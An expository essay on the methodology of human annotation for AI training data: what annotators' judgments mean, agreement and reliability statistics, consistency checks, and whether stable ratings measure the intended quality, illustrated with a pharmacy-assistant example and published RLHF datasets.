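As evidence about a fact, the votes need a calculation. Suppose the annotators judge independently, each is right 70% of the time whether or not an answer is harmful, and answer A was as likely to be harmful as not before anyone voted. A "harmful" vote is then 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if the answer is harmful as if it isn't. Each "not harmful" vote cancels one of these, which leaves two:

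odds of harm = (0.7 / 0.3)^(6 − 4) = 5.44

Odds of 5.44 to 1 correspond to a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 84%. Coyne considers a yes-or-no label defensible for facts, but storing only "harmful" here would leave out the 16% chance that the label is wrong.

The 84% depends heavily on the assumptions. If the annotators are right only 60% of the time, it falls to 69%. If only one in ten such answers is harmful to begin with, it falls to 38%. And if two of the six copied a third annotator, each side has only four independent votes and the probability is back to 50%.

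If the chain wants to know community opinion, the label is 60%, the share who chose answer A. Ten people give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 83%. With 100 people and the same 60–40 split, the interval narrows to about 50–69%. If the chain instead treated those 100 votes as evidence about a fact, and assumed that the annotators were independent and 70% accurate, the 20-vote margin would give odds of more than 20 million to 1 in favor of A. Odds that extreme are a reason to doubt those assumptions rather than to be certain about A.

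If the annotators have authority, a fair vote decides the question, and the chain must treat answer A as harmful. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority. The group must be random or representative, and the designers probably also have to agree to be guided by it. Majority rule is usually the default, and it is easier to defend when the same people vote on many questions, because those who lose one vote can win another. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that a majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, which is a decision about whose views should count. If only the four dissenters take blood pressure tablets, equal weights let six people who face no risk from the drug interaction outvote them.

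### The roles in landmark pipelines

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." They chose contractors partly by agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%, wrote the contractors' instructions, and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne also counts two earlier projects as extension, including one from 2020 whose developers defined good summaries by their own judgment.

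But the quotation is only part of what Ouyang and colleagues wrote. They listed the contractors' preferences before their own, and also included those of the customers who supplied the prompts. To limit costs, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. The researchers may have wanted the contractors to apply the researchers' judgment, but much of the data had no second label to show whether another contractor would have judged the same way.

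Coyne's example of using annotators' answers as evidence is Anthropic's early work, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. That would be a poor result for a team trying to extend its own judgment, but it is less of a problem when the answers are used as evidence, since two independent judges who were each right 75% of the time would agree about that often.

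Coyne also assigns a 2022 DeepMind project to the evidence role, because it asked annotators whether outputs broke specific rules, such as one against financial advice. This classification is debatable, because Coyne says elsewhere that designers who write specific principles put their own preferences into them, and that seems equally true of DeepMind's rules.

The examples of authority are weaker. One is "jury learning," a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportion. The other, from 2024, gives priority in training to the groups that the model serves worst. Both address whose judgment should count, but a jury that the developer selects hardly meets Coyne's own condition that annotators be random or representative, and giving a group priority in training doesn't let its members decide.

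### What goes wrong when roles mix

Coyne describes three failures that come from mixing roles. The first is self-defeat, in which one part of a pipeline undermines another. For example, a team that wants community standards undermines its own goal if it removes annotators who disagree with the designers. Coyne finds mild cases in both landmark projects. OpenAI selected annotators for agreement but also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which is a question about expertise. Anthropic wanted the workers' own judgment but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Such discussions may have been necessary, but they make annotators less independent, which the 84% calculation doesn't account for.

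Fragmentation occurs when vague instructions leave each annotator to choose a role. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without being told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive themselves. The researchers also told them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, reports that workers there also lacked clear guidelines on what was harmless. When the task was to provoke harmful outputs, most tried racist, violent or illegal topics, but some asked harmless questions, such as whether time flows only forward. Coyne suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that fragmentation partly explains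 why annotators so often disagree.

Misattribution is a mismatch between how a team describes its pipeline and how the pipeline works. Coyne considers it especially serious because it can hide who is responsible. If the pharmacy chain announces that a public panel decides what is harmful but quietly removes panelists who disagree with its managers, the panel will seem to share the blame for decisions that the managers controlled.

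Outsiders often can't tell which role a team had in mind for its annotators. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed public documents on six model families from five companies. It was often unclear who had chosen the training objectives, and the companies disclosed little about how they selected and trained annotators. Anyone assessing another team's labels should therefore ask for the recruitment criteria, the exact instructions and the rule for removing annotators, which are better evidence of the role than the team's own description of it.

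Some of these purposes can be combined. Extension can be combined with evidence if the designers want only to track the facts, because they then extend their judgment by recruiting people who know the facts. Authority can also be combined with evidence, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because jurors are chosen at random and partly because juries tend to get things right. But authority can't be combined with extension, because annotators have no independent authority if the designers select them for agreement and overrule them at will.

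### Choosing a role for each grade

Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with the annotators' role depending mainly on what kind of standard the question involves. To grade factual correctness, the pharmacy chain needs pharmacists, because the annotators should supply evidence about a fact. To measure user preference, it needs evidence from a representative sample of customers. To measure clarity, it should give customers a comprehension test. For style, such as how cheerful the assistant sounds, Coyne thinks the company may use annotators to extend its own taste, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds.

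Appropriateness is the hardest case. Coyne rules out treating answers as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, which leaves extension or authority. Extension keeps responsibility with the chain, which is valuable if an answer injures someone. Authority gives a say to the people who bear the risk. The chain can defend either choice, but it can't claim public legitimacy for a decision its own managers made. It must also decide how much each grade counts, and Coyne concedes that this raises the question of roles again.

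Designers who use an LLM judge still face this choice. In constitutional AI, a language model grades outputs under written principles. When the designers choose those principles, Coyne sees this as extension, since the model extends their judgment. When a representative public body writes the principles instead, the model extends that body's judgment.

### Final but not infallible

Coyne says that annotators with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. That leaves open whether their decision can be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart addressed a similar question about courts in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a game. Without an official scorer, players apply the scoring rule themselves. Once there is an official scorer, the scorer's rulings are final and the players' own counts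 no longer affect the result. But the scorer still has a duty to apply the same rule. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has made a mistake.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion," in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer in that game can't be wrong, because no other rule determines the correct score.

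Suppose a representative panel votes six to four that answer A is not harmful. If the chain has defined harm to include omitting a serious drug interaction, the panel is mistaken, like the drunken scorer, even though its ruling may be final. If the chain hasn't defined harm at all, the panel is playing scorer's discretion, and no check could find an error in its labels. Coyne's version of authority lies between these two cases, since it requires the panel's decision to be at least a reasonable view of what "harmful" means. Hart similarly thinks that rules have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge where officials must choose. The chain could give the panel authority over uncertain cases, such as an answer that mentions the kidney risk only in its last line, but not over clear omissions.

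Hart adds that a game can survive occasional bad rulings, but if bad rulings become frequent and the players accept them, the players are no longer playing the same game. The chain could include clear cases among the panel's questions and count how often the panel gets them wrong.

Hart distinguished ordinary games, where a player who states the score is trying to apply the scoring rule, from the game of "scorer's discretion," where the player can only predict what the scorer will say. Reward models are like the player in the second game, because developers train them only to predict annotators' choices.

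Courts have safeguards that annotation usually lacks. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) distinguishes two parts of a judge's verdict. The judge declares a result, which ends the dispute, and asserts that the result is right under the law, which the judge must defend with reasons that a party can challenge on appeal. An annotator's click declares a result but usually comes with no reasons. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison and warns that annotators can set precedents at will. A panel with authority should therefore record a short reason for each ruling, so that others can contest it.

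Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, objects that Hart's view leads to a contradiction, since it implies that it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. Whether or not courts can avoid this problem, the chain can avoid it by storing the panel's decision to allow answer A and the current estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful as separate entries.

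### Whether there is one true label

Using annotators' answers as evidence about a fact assumes that the fact exists. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) argues that people create ground truths through choices about categories, instruments and sources. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and reached 74% accuracy. When the team merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. In another dataset, the creators put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and didn't record which ones they were, so later users can't tell which mushrooms are known to be poisonous.

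These cases show that labels depend on choices, and that undocumented choices can mislead later users. Högberg and colleagues reasonably recommend stating the context in which a dataset is reliable and testing models against several alternative ground truths. But the examples don't show that the labeled facts are constructed too. Classifying an unfamiliar mushroom as poisonous doesn't make it poisonous. Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that datasets represent natural facts by arguing that different choices would have produced a different ground truth. That is true, but one dataset can still be more accurate than another.

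Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, ask when developers may assume a single true value. They compare two models of a label:

- **Shared truth:** label = the item's true value + error
- **Individual truth:** label = the item's shared value + the annotator's own stable interpretation + error

In both models, error can come from a difficult item, an annotator's lasting habits or a passing cause such as tiredness. If people disagree mainly because some items are hard for everyone, assuming a single truth is defensible. If the disagreement depends on particular annotators, or on pairs who consistently accept each other's reasoning, individual truths become more plausible.

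Chew and colleagues tried this on 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and explained why. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The variance in these judgments was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.02 for the original labelers and 0.23 for particular pairings of labeler and judge. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better.

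The numbers support that conclusion only weakly. Differences between judges make up about half of the total, but they may reflect only how strict each judge was, and strict and lenient judges can agree about what a sentence means. The pairings, which are the most direct sign of different interpretations, make up about 10%, compared with 40% for items. Chew and colleagues warn that structured disagreement doesn't prove that there are several truths. Two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, or experts may disagree with novices because the novices are wrong.

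The two papers mostly don't conflict. Högberg and colleagues focus on the choices that define a label. Chew and colleagues ask whether annotators' answers behave like measurements of one value once somebody has made those choices. The pharmacy chain can construct its definition of harm and still find that only one label for answer A fits it.

Taken literally, Högberg and colleagues' broader statement that all truths are constructed does conflict with the shared-truth model, which assumes a true value that annotators can miss. The Mars and mushroom examples don't support that statement. The statistical test can't refute it, because annotators who share a false belief would produce the same pattern as annotators who have all found the truth. So would annotators whom a research team had trained until they agreed with the team.

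## Checking whether annotators give stable answers

The pharmacy chain needs judgments that don't change for irrelevant reasons, whether it wants annotators to apply its policy, supply evidence or speak for customers. If an annotator calls the same answer harmless in the morning and harmful in the afternoon, the chain has learned little about the drug or the annotator's opinion. It can look for such changes by comparing annotators with one another, asking the same annotator again, rewording the question, or showing the answers in a different order.

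### Agreement between annotators

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for it. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means the annotators systematically disagree.

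Suppose two annotators each prefer answer A in half of their comparisons and answer B in the other half. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick A 25% of the time and both pick B another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree 73% of the time:

κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

Now suppose they label single answers as harmful or harmless, and each says "harmless" 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they agree on 86% of the answers:

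κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

Percentage agreement went up while kappa fell by half because most answers are harmless, which makes it easy to agree on them. Out of 100 answers, each annotator calls ten harmful, but they agree on only three of those, compared with the one expected by chance. Their other 83 agreements are all on harmless answers.

Researchers call high agreement with low kappa the "κ paradox," and some prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is steadier when one label dominates. For the same 100 answers, AC1 is 0.83. *Play Favorites* (2025), whose labels were also heavily skewed, reports for a similar reason that all three annotators agreed on 81% of items. Such figures accurately describe overall agreement, but the chain is mainly trying to catch harmful answers, and a reader who saw only the 0.83 wouldn't know that its annotators usually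 disagree about which answers are harmful. Publishing the full table of counts makes that disagreement visible.

Comparing annotators in pairs can also help locate the source of disagreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatizing fell to 39% in the third round. The pairwise figures suggested that the drop came from a new annotator, who barely agreed with the two returning ones (AC1 of 0.08 and 0.11). The figures couldn't show which of the three understood stigma correctly.

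Very high agreement can also be suspicious. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labeled within the same minute, and about 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. The gap may arise because people's standards drift over time, but annotators who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be discussing their answers.

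### Rates in published preference data

In 2022, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Two students judged each pair and could choose A, B or neither. They agreed on 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two annotators and missing labels, was 0.12.

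The 59% and the 56% are close, but one shows much better agreement than the other. The students had three options, which they used 43%, 37% and 20% of the time, so chance would produce only about 36% agreement. With two equally popular options, it would produce 50%. The students also directly contradicted each other, with one choosing A and the other B, on just 19% of pairs. An agreement percentage therefore means little unless readers know how many options the annotators had and how often they used each.

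No minimum agreement score is generally accepted. James notes that researchers dispute the thresholds behind the usual verbal grades for kappa, from "poor" to "almost perfect." *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people coded texts for some concept. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the more reliable half of the studies and 0.28 in the other half. Outsiders mostly can't check how stable annotators' answers were for the newest AI systems. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

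### What averaging can repair

The chain can make up for unreliable individuals by averaging several ratings of each answer. Suppose half of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between the answers and half from the raters' own errors. A single rater then has a reliability of 0.5. Averaging five raters leaves the real differences as they were but divides the error variance by five, from 0.5 to 0.1. Reliability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any single-rater reliability r and any number of raters k:

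reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated language models' responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. From that correlation, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for the nine together, matching the figure the paper reports.

The formula gives less encouraging results when individual raters are very unreliable. If a single rater's reliability is 0.1, averaging five raters raises it to only 0.36, and reaching 0.83 would take 45 raters. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all five raters give answer A extra points for its warm tone, those points remain in the average. Finally, the formula counts every difference between raters as error, including differences of opinion that may be worth recording.

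### Asking the same annotator again

Low agreement between two annotators could mean that they hold different settled views, or that neither has a settled view. To find out which, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice, with enough time or other work in between for them to forget their first answer. This is called a test-retest check.

Few published studies check whether annotators repeat their choices when comparing answers, and those that do are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better." The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their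 models. That seems sensible, but the gap could be due to chance because there were only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences.

How stable an annotator's answers are depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labeled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and gave the same labels at least 99% of the time when the same phrases came up weeks or months later. The paper treats this as an upper bound, since stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then did so again months later. The divisions fell in much the same places, but the labels changed in every myth. An annotator for the pharmacy chain could similarly find the sentence about kidneys every time but change their answer about whether leaving it out would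 be harmful, so the repeats should test the judgment the chain intends to use.

A changed answer isn't always a mistake. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study in which people labeled the same texts before and after the main task, to see how practice had changed their judgment. An annotator who learns about a drug interaction halfway through the job ought to change some answers. People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, which makes their judgment look more stable than it is. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, suggests avoiding repeated questions by checking whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Annotators who always choose the shorter answer would pass this check, so it can detect inconsistent judgments but not a bad rule applied consistently.

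### Rewording the question and reversing the order

The rewording check asks annotators the same question in two different wordings. If an annotator says that answer A is "safe to send" but also that it "could hurt the customer," the wording is affecting their judgment. It is difficult to write two versions that mean the same thing. For example, "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent, because a short answer can be accurate but leave out important information.

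Reversing the order of the answers detects a different fault, a preference for one side. An annotator who always clicks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent if the question is repeated unchanged, but will reverse every choice when the answers swap sides. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a test in which people rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings were highly stable. That is reassuring, but order has less scope to affect a similarity rating than a choice of the better answer. Developers give LLM judges similar consistency tests.

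Without a reversal test, other evidence can help show whether annotators favor an answer for its position. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But they also gave the first answers higher scores when they saw each answer on its own, so the researchers attributed the preference to quality rather than position. If the chain repeats comparisons with the answers reversed, it should also repeat some in the original order. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether the order or the passage of time changed an annotator's mind.

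### Answers without opinions behind them

These checks come largely from survey researchers, who have long worried that respondents may have no opinion to report. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI developers should worry about this too.

In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked about the same policy at different times, gave answers with a correlation close to zero. He introduced the idea of non-attitudes to explain this. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically. Even well-informed people lack stable opinions on questions they have never considered, and few have considered which of two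 paragraphs about ibuprofen they would rather receive.

A second line of research concerns constructed preferences, which people form when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others found that people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher score. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than about a 10% mortality rate. John Zaller explained such results by proposing that people have many considerations in mind and answer from whichever are prominent at the moment. A customer may judge answer A by its tone after seeing a friendly greeting, but by what it leaves out after reading a news story about kidney failure.

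Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort annotators' answers into four types. The pharmacy examples here are additions to their scheme:

| Type | Typical sign | Pharmacy example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Large changes when the same question is repeated | A customer scores "Thanks for getting in touch" at 20, then at 90 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Changes with wording or context | A customer likes answer A when asked about "friendly service" but not when asked about "good advice" | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
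| Measurement artifact | Illogical scores, or groups that read a criterion differently | A customer gives a blank reply 90 points | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Stable over time and across wordings, and a good predictor of real choices | A customer prefers answer B each time and later asks for more like it | Use it for training, and preserve disagreements |

Stable answers may still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pass every consistency check.

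### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

To see how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from their own conversations with language models on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

The researchers used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and paired prompts whose lists were close. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

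Ghafouri and colleagues report that only 27% of PRISM annotators had even one inconsistent pair. They also say that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine, but that median presumably leaves out everyone who was consistent. The 36% for PluriHarms should also be read with care, because it includes pairs of prompts that differ in substance, which a careful annotator should score differently.

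The closest thing to a retest is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person scored an identical reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply was neutral, which could seem either balanced or evasive. One artifact was a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words; the same person gave it 1 on another occasion.

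The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to answers that had already changed, so it can't tell us the share among all preference labels. It also depends on the researchers' judgment that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They matched the prompt and reply but not the surrounding conversation, and some replies, such as one agreeing to change the topic, could deserve different scores in different conversations. Differences in context are less likely to explain the scores for "Hi there!"

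No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each annotator's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores for these pairs differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but in 8% of cases annotators rated the milder one as worse by more than 15 points. The researchers interpret the large gaps on equivalent prompts as constructed preferences and the reversals as non-attitudes.

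A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and at least one decision is doubtful. Both versions of a question about reverse-engineering software mention security work, but only one adds "without exploiting them." In a different pair, the researchers treated a stated safe purpose as a real reason for a lower harm score. Because there are so few pairs, the 17% is better evidence that wording can matter a great deal than it is evidence of how often it does.

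### The 18.6% of flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts.

They also measured inconsistency by sorting the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculating how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this variance by the variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's scores. A ratio of 1 means the scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts, and a ratio well below 1 means the annotator gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

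This ratio does not measure whether people repeat their answers. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, and an annotator who tells them apart will get a higher ratio, and so seem less consistent, than one who rates them all as harmful. That may partly explain why annotators in the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. The researchers read this gap as a sign that unstable answers make labels more lenient. It could also mean that people who judge prompts one by one find fewer of them harmful.

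To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view, counting scores above 50 as "harmful." Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 labels. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two (28 of 150), although only the 17 came from removing inconsistent annotators. Li and colleagues also chose 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where cases are borderline, so fewer labels would probably flip in ordinary data. Still, 11% is too many to ignore in a safety dataset, and whoever sets the rule for excluding annotators is partly deciding what counts as harmful.

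### Whether a wavering answer is useless

Suppose a customer would choose answer A 75% of the time. If asked twice, they would give the same answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50% expected from coin flips. The tendency is still usable, because a majority of five such customers would pick A about 90% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the tendency as a reward difference of 1.1. A defender of standard practice can therefore say that inconsistent answers just reflect weak preferences, which reward models already allow for.

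Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better statistical models could account for some of the inconsistency. But they argue that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about what someone values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the framing stays the same. Their argument is strongest for wording effects. If the customer's 75% falls to 40% when the chain replaces "friendly" with "reliable" on the form, collecting more answers to either version will only measure that version's effect more precisely.

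For answers that vary from day to day, the defender has a better case, but the data often can't show whether it is right. Ignoring ties, the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if everyone had an 80% chance of choosing one particular reply in each pair, or if people had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, since all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. Extra labels would make the preferred reply clearer for every pair in the first case, but would leave almost two-thirds of the pairs tied in the second. An "I can't judge" option, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, is a more direct way to find the pairs on which people choose at random.

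They also recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough, but that is too few to tell weak preferences from none. Out of 20 repeats, someone flipping a coin would match on about 10 and the 75% customer on 12 or 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 repeats each, as in their cost example, the expected numbers of matches are 50 and 62 or 63.

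Filtering also risks removing people whose views are unusual but real. Li and colleagues found that annotators who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm scores, while those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio. A filter based on the ratio therefore probably wouldn't remove one demographic group in particular. But it would remove more of the lenient annotators, including any who had thought carefully and concluded that most borderline prompts are harmless. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still unknown whether filtering improves reward models.

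The pharmacy chain can reduce this risk by excluding annotators only for contradicting themselves on repeated questions, never for disagreeing with others. It should also publish the results with and without the excluded annotators.

### Unclear tasks and different people

According to *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), annotators may differ because an item is ambiguous, they are unsure, they really disagree or several answers are correct. These causes should have different effects when the same people do a task in two formats. Items that are hard for everyone should be hard in both formats. People with settled views should keep them. If the task is unclear, people's answers should change with the format.

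Dsouza and Kovatchev had students choose between two answers and score each answer from 1 to 5 on separate occasions, then worked out which answer the scores favored. The students' scores matched their own direct choices for 60% of the pairs. Two different students choosing directly agreed almost as often (59%), although kappa was somewhat lower (0.40 against 0.50). The pairs that caused sharp disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only 25%. The researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task.

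The conclusion fits the survey research, in which people who choose one option may score another higher. But the evidence has gaps. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the task was unclear from the start. Only two students judged each pair, which makes the list of ambiguous pairs unreliable. No student did the same format twice, so some of the 40% who seemed to change their minds between formats might have done so even if the format had stayed the same. The 68% retest result from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that many would have. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that dropping the most disputed pairs raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64, but removing disagreements always raises agreement.

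The chain could fill the main gap by giving annotators the same form twice and a different form once. If each annotator's answers match 75% of the time on the same form and 60% of the time across forms, changing the form lowers agreement by about 15 percentage points.

Asking for reasons helps separate the remaining causes. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their explanations showed that those who disagreed were often answering different questions about the text. In about 13% of cases, people gave the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who reasoned similarly usually chose the same label. So if one annotator approves of answer A because it is friendly and another rejects it because it omits the kidney risk, the chain should first split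 the question in two. If both mention the missing risk and still disagree about whether A is acceptable, clearer instructions won't resolve the disagreement, though they may hide it.

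## Checking whether stable answers measure the intended quality

Suppose the pharmacy chain's annotators now pass every consistency check, but all of them give answer A extra points for its warm tone even though the form is about facts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links systematic errors like this one to validity and random errors to reliability. Making the same systematic error increases the annotators' agreement.

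To see how large the problem can be, suppose that each correctness rating is the sum of three independent parts:

rating = correctness + tone + the annotator's own error

Suppose correctness accounts for 30% of the variance in single ratings, tone for 40% and the annotator's own error for 30%. Two annotators share the first two parts, so their ratings correlate at 0.7. Averaging five annotators cuts the error variance from 0.30 to 0.06 and raises reliability to 0.70 / 0.76, or 0.92. But the average's correlation with correctness is only the square root of 0.30 / 0.76, or 0.63, and adding more annotators could raise it only to about 0.65. Nobody could detect this problem from the ratings alone, because 60% correctness and 10% tone would produce exactly the same agreement.

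### One judge and two panels

SummEval, a dataset that researchers often use to test automatic graders, contains 1,600 summaries that 16 summarization systems produced from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts did a second round after seeing one another's scores.

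Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had six sizes of one language model, Qwen2.5, score the same summaries. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The ranges below cover the four qualities:

| Who is predicting the scores | Correlation with the experts | Correlation with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
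| The largest judge | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| The expert panel's average | – | 0.01–0.07 |
| One panel member, against the rest of the same panel | 0.60–0.93 | 0.61–0.63 |

A developer would think this judge fairly good after testing it against the experts, but useless after testing it against the crowdworkers. Using a more capable model as the judge didn't bring it into agreement with the crowdworkers. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

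Unreliable ratings can't explain why the judge's coherence scores correlate much more strongly with the experts' ratings than with the crowdworkers'. Random error limits how high a correlation can go, so researchers sometimes correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability. The reliability of the panel's average coherence rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, and with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033. Narayanan also checked whether the crowdworkers were giving each summary one overall grade. If so, their overall scores should have resembled the experts' overall scores, but the two correlated at only 0.07.

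The panels did differ in where their scores varied. Narayanan calculated eta squared (η²), the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups of items rather than within them. If a panel can tell that some systems write better summaries than others, the systems' average scores will differ, and η² by system will be well above chance. With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, random scores would give an η² of about 15/1,599, or 0.009. The experts' η² was 0.18 to 0.34, while the crowdworkers' was 0.006 to 0.012, no better than chance.

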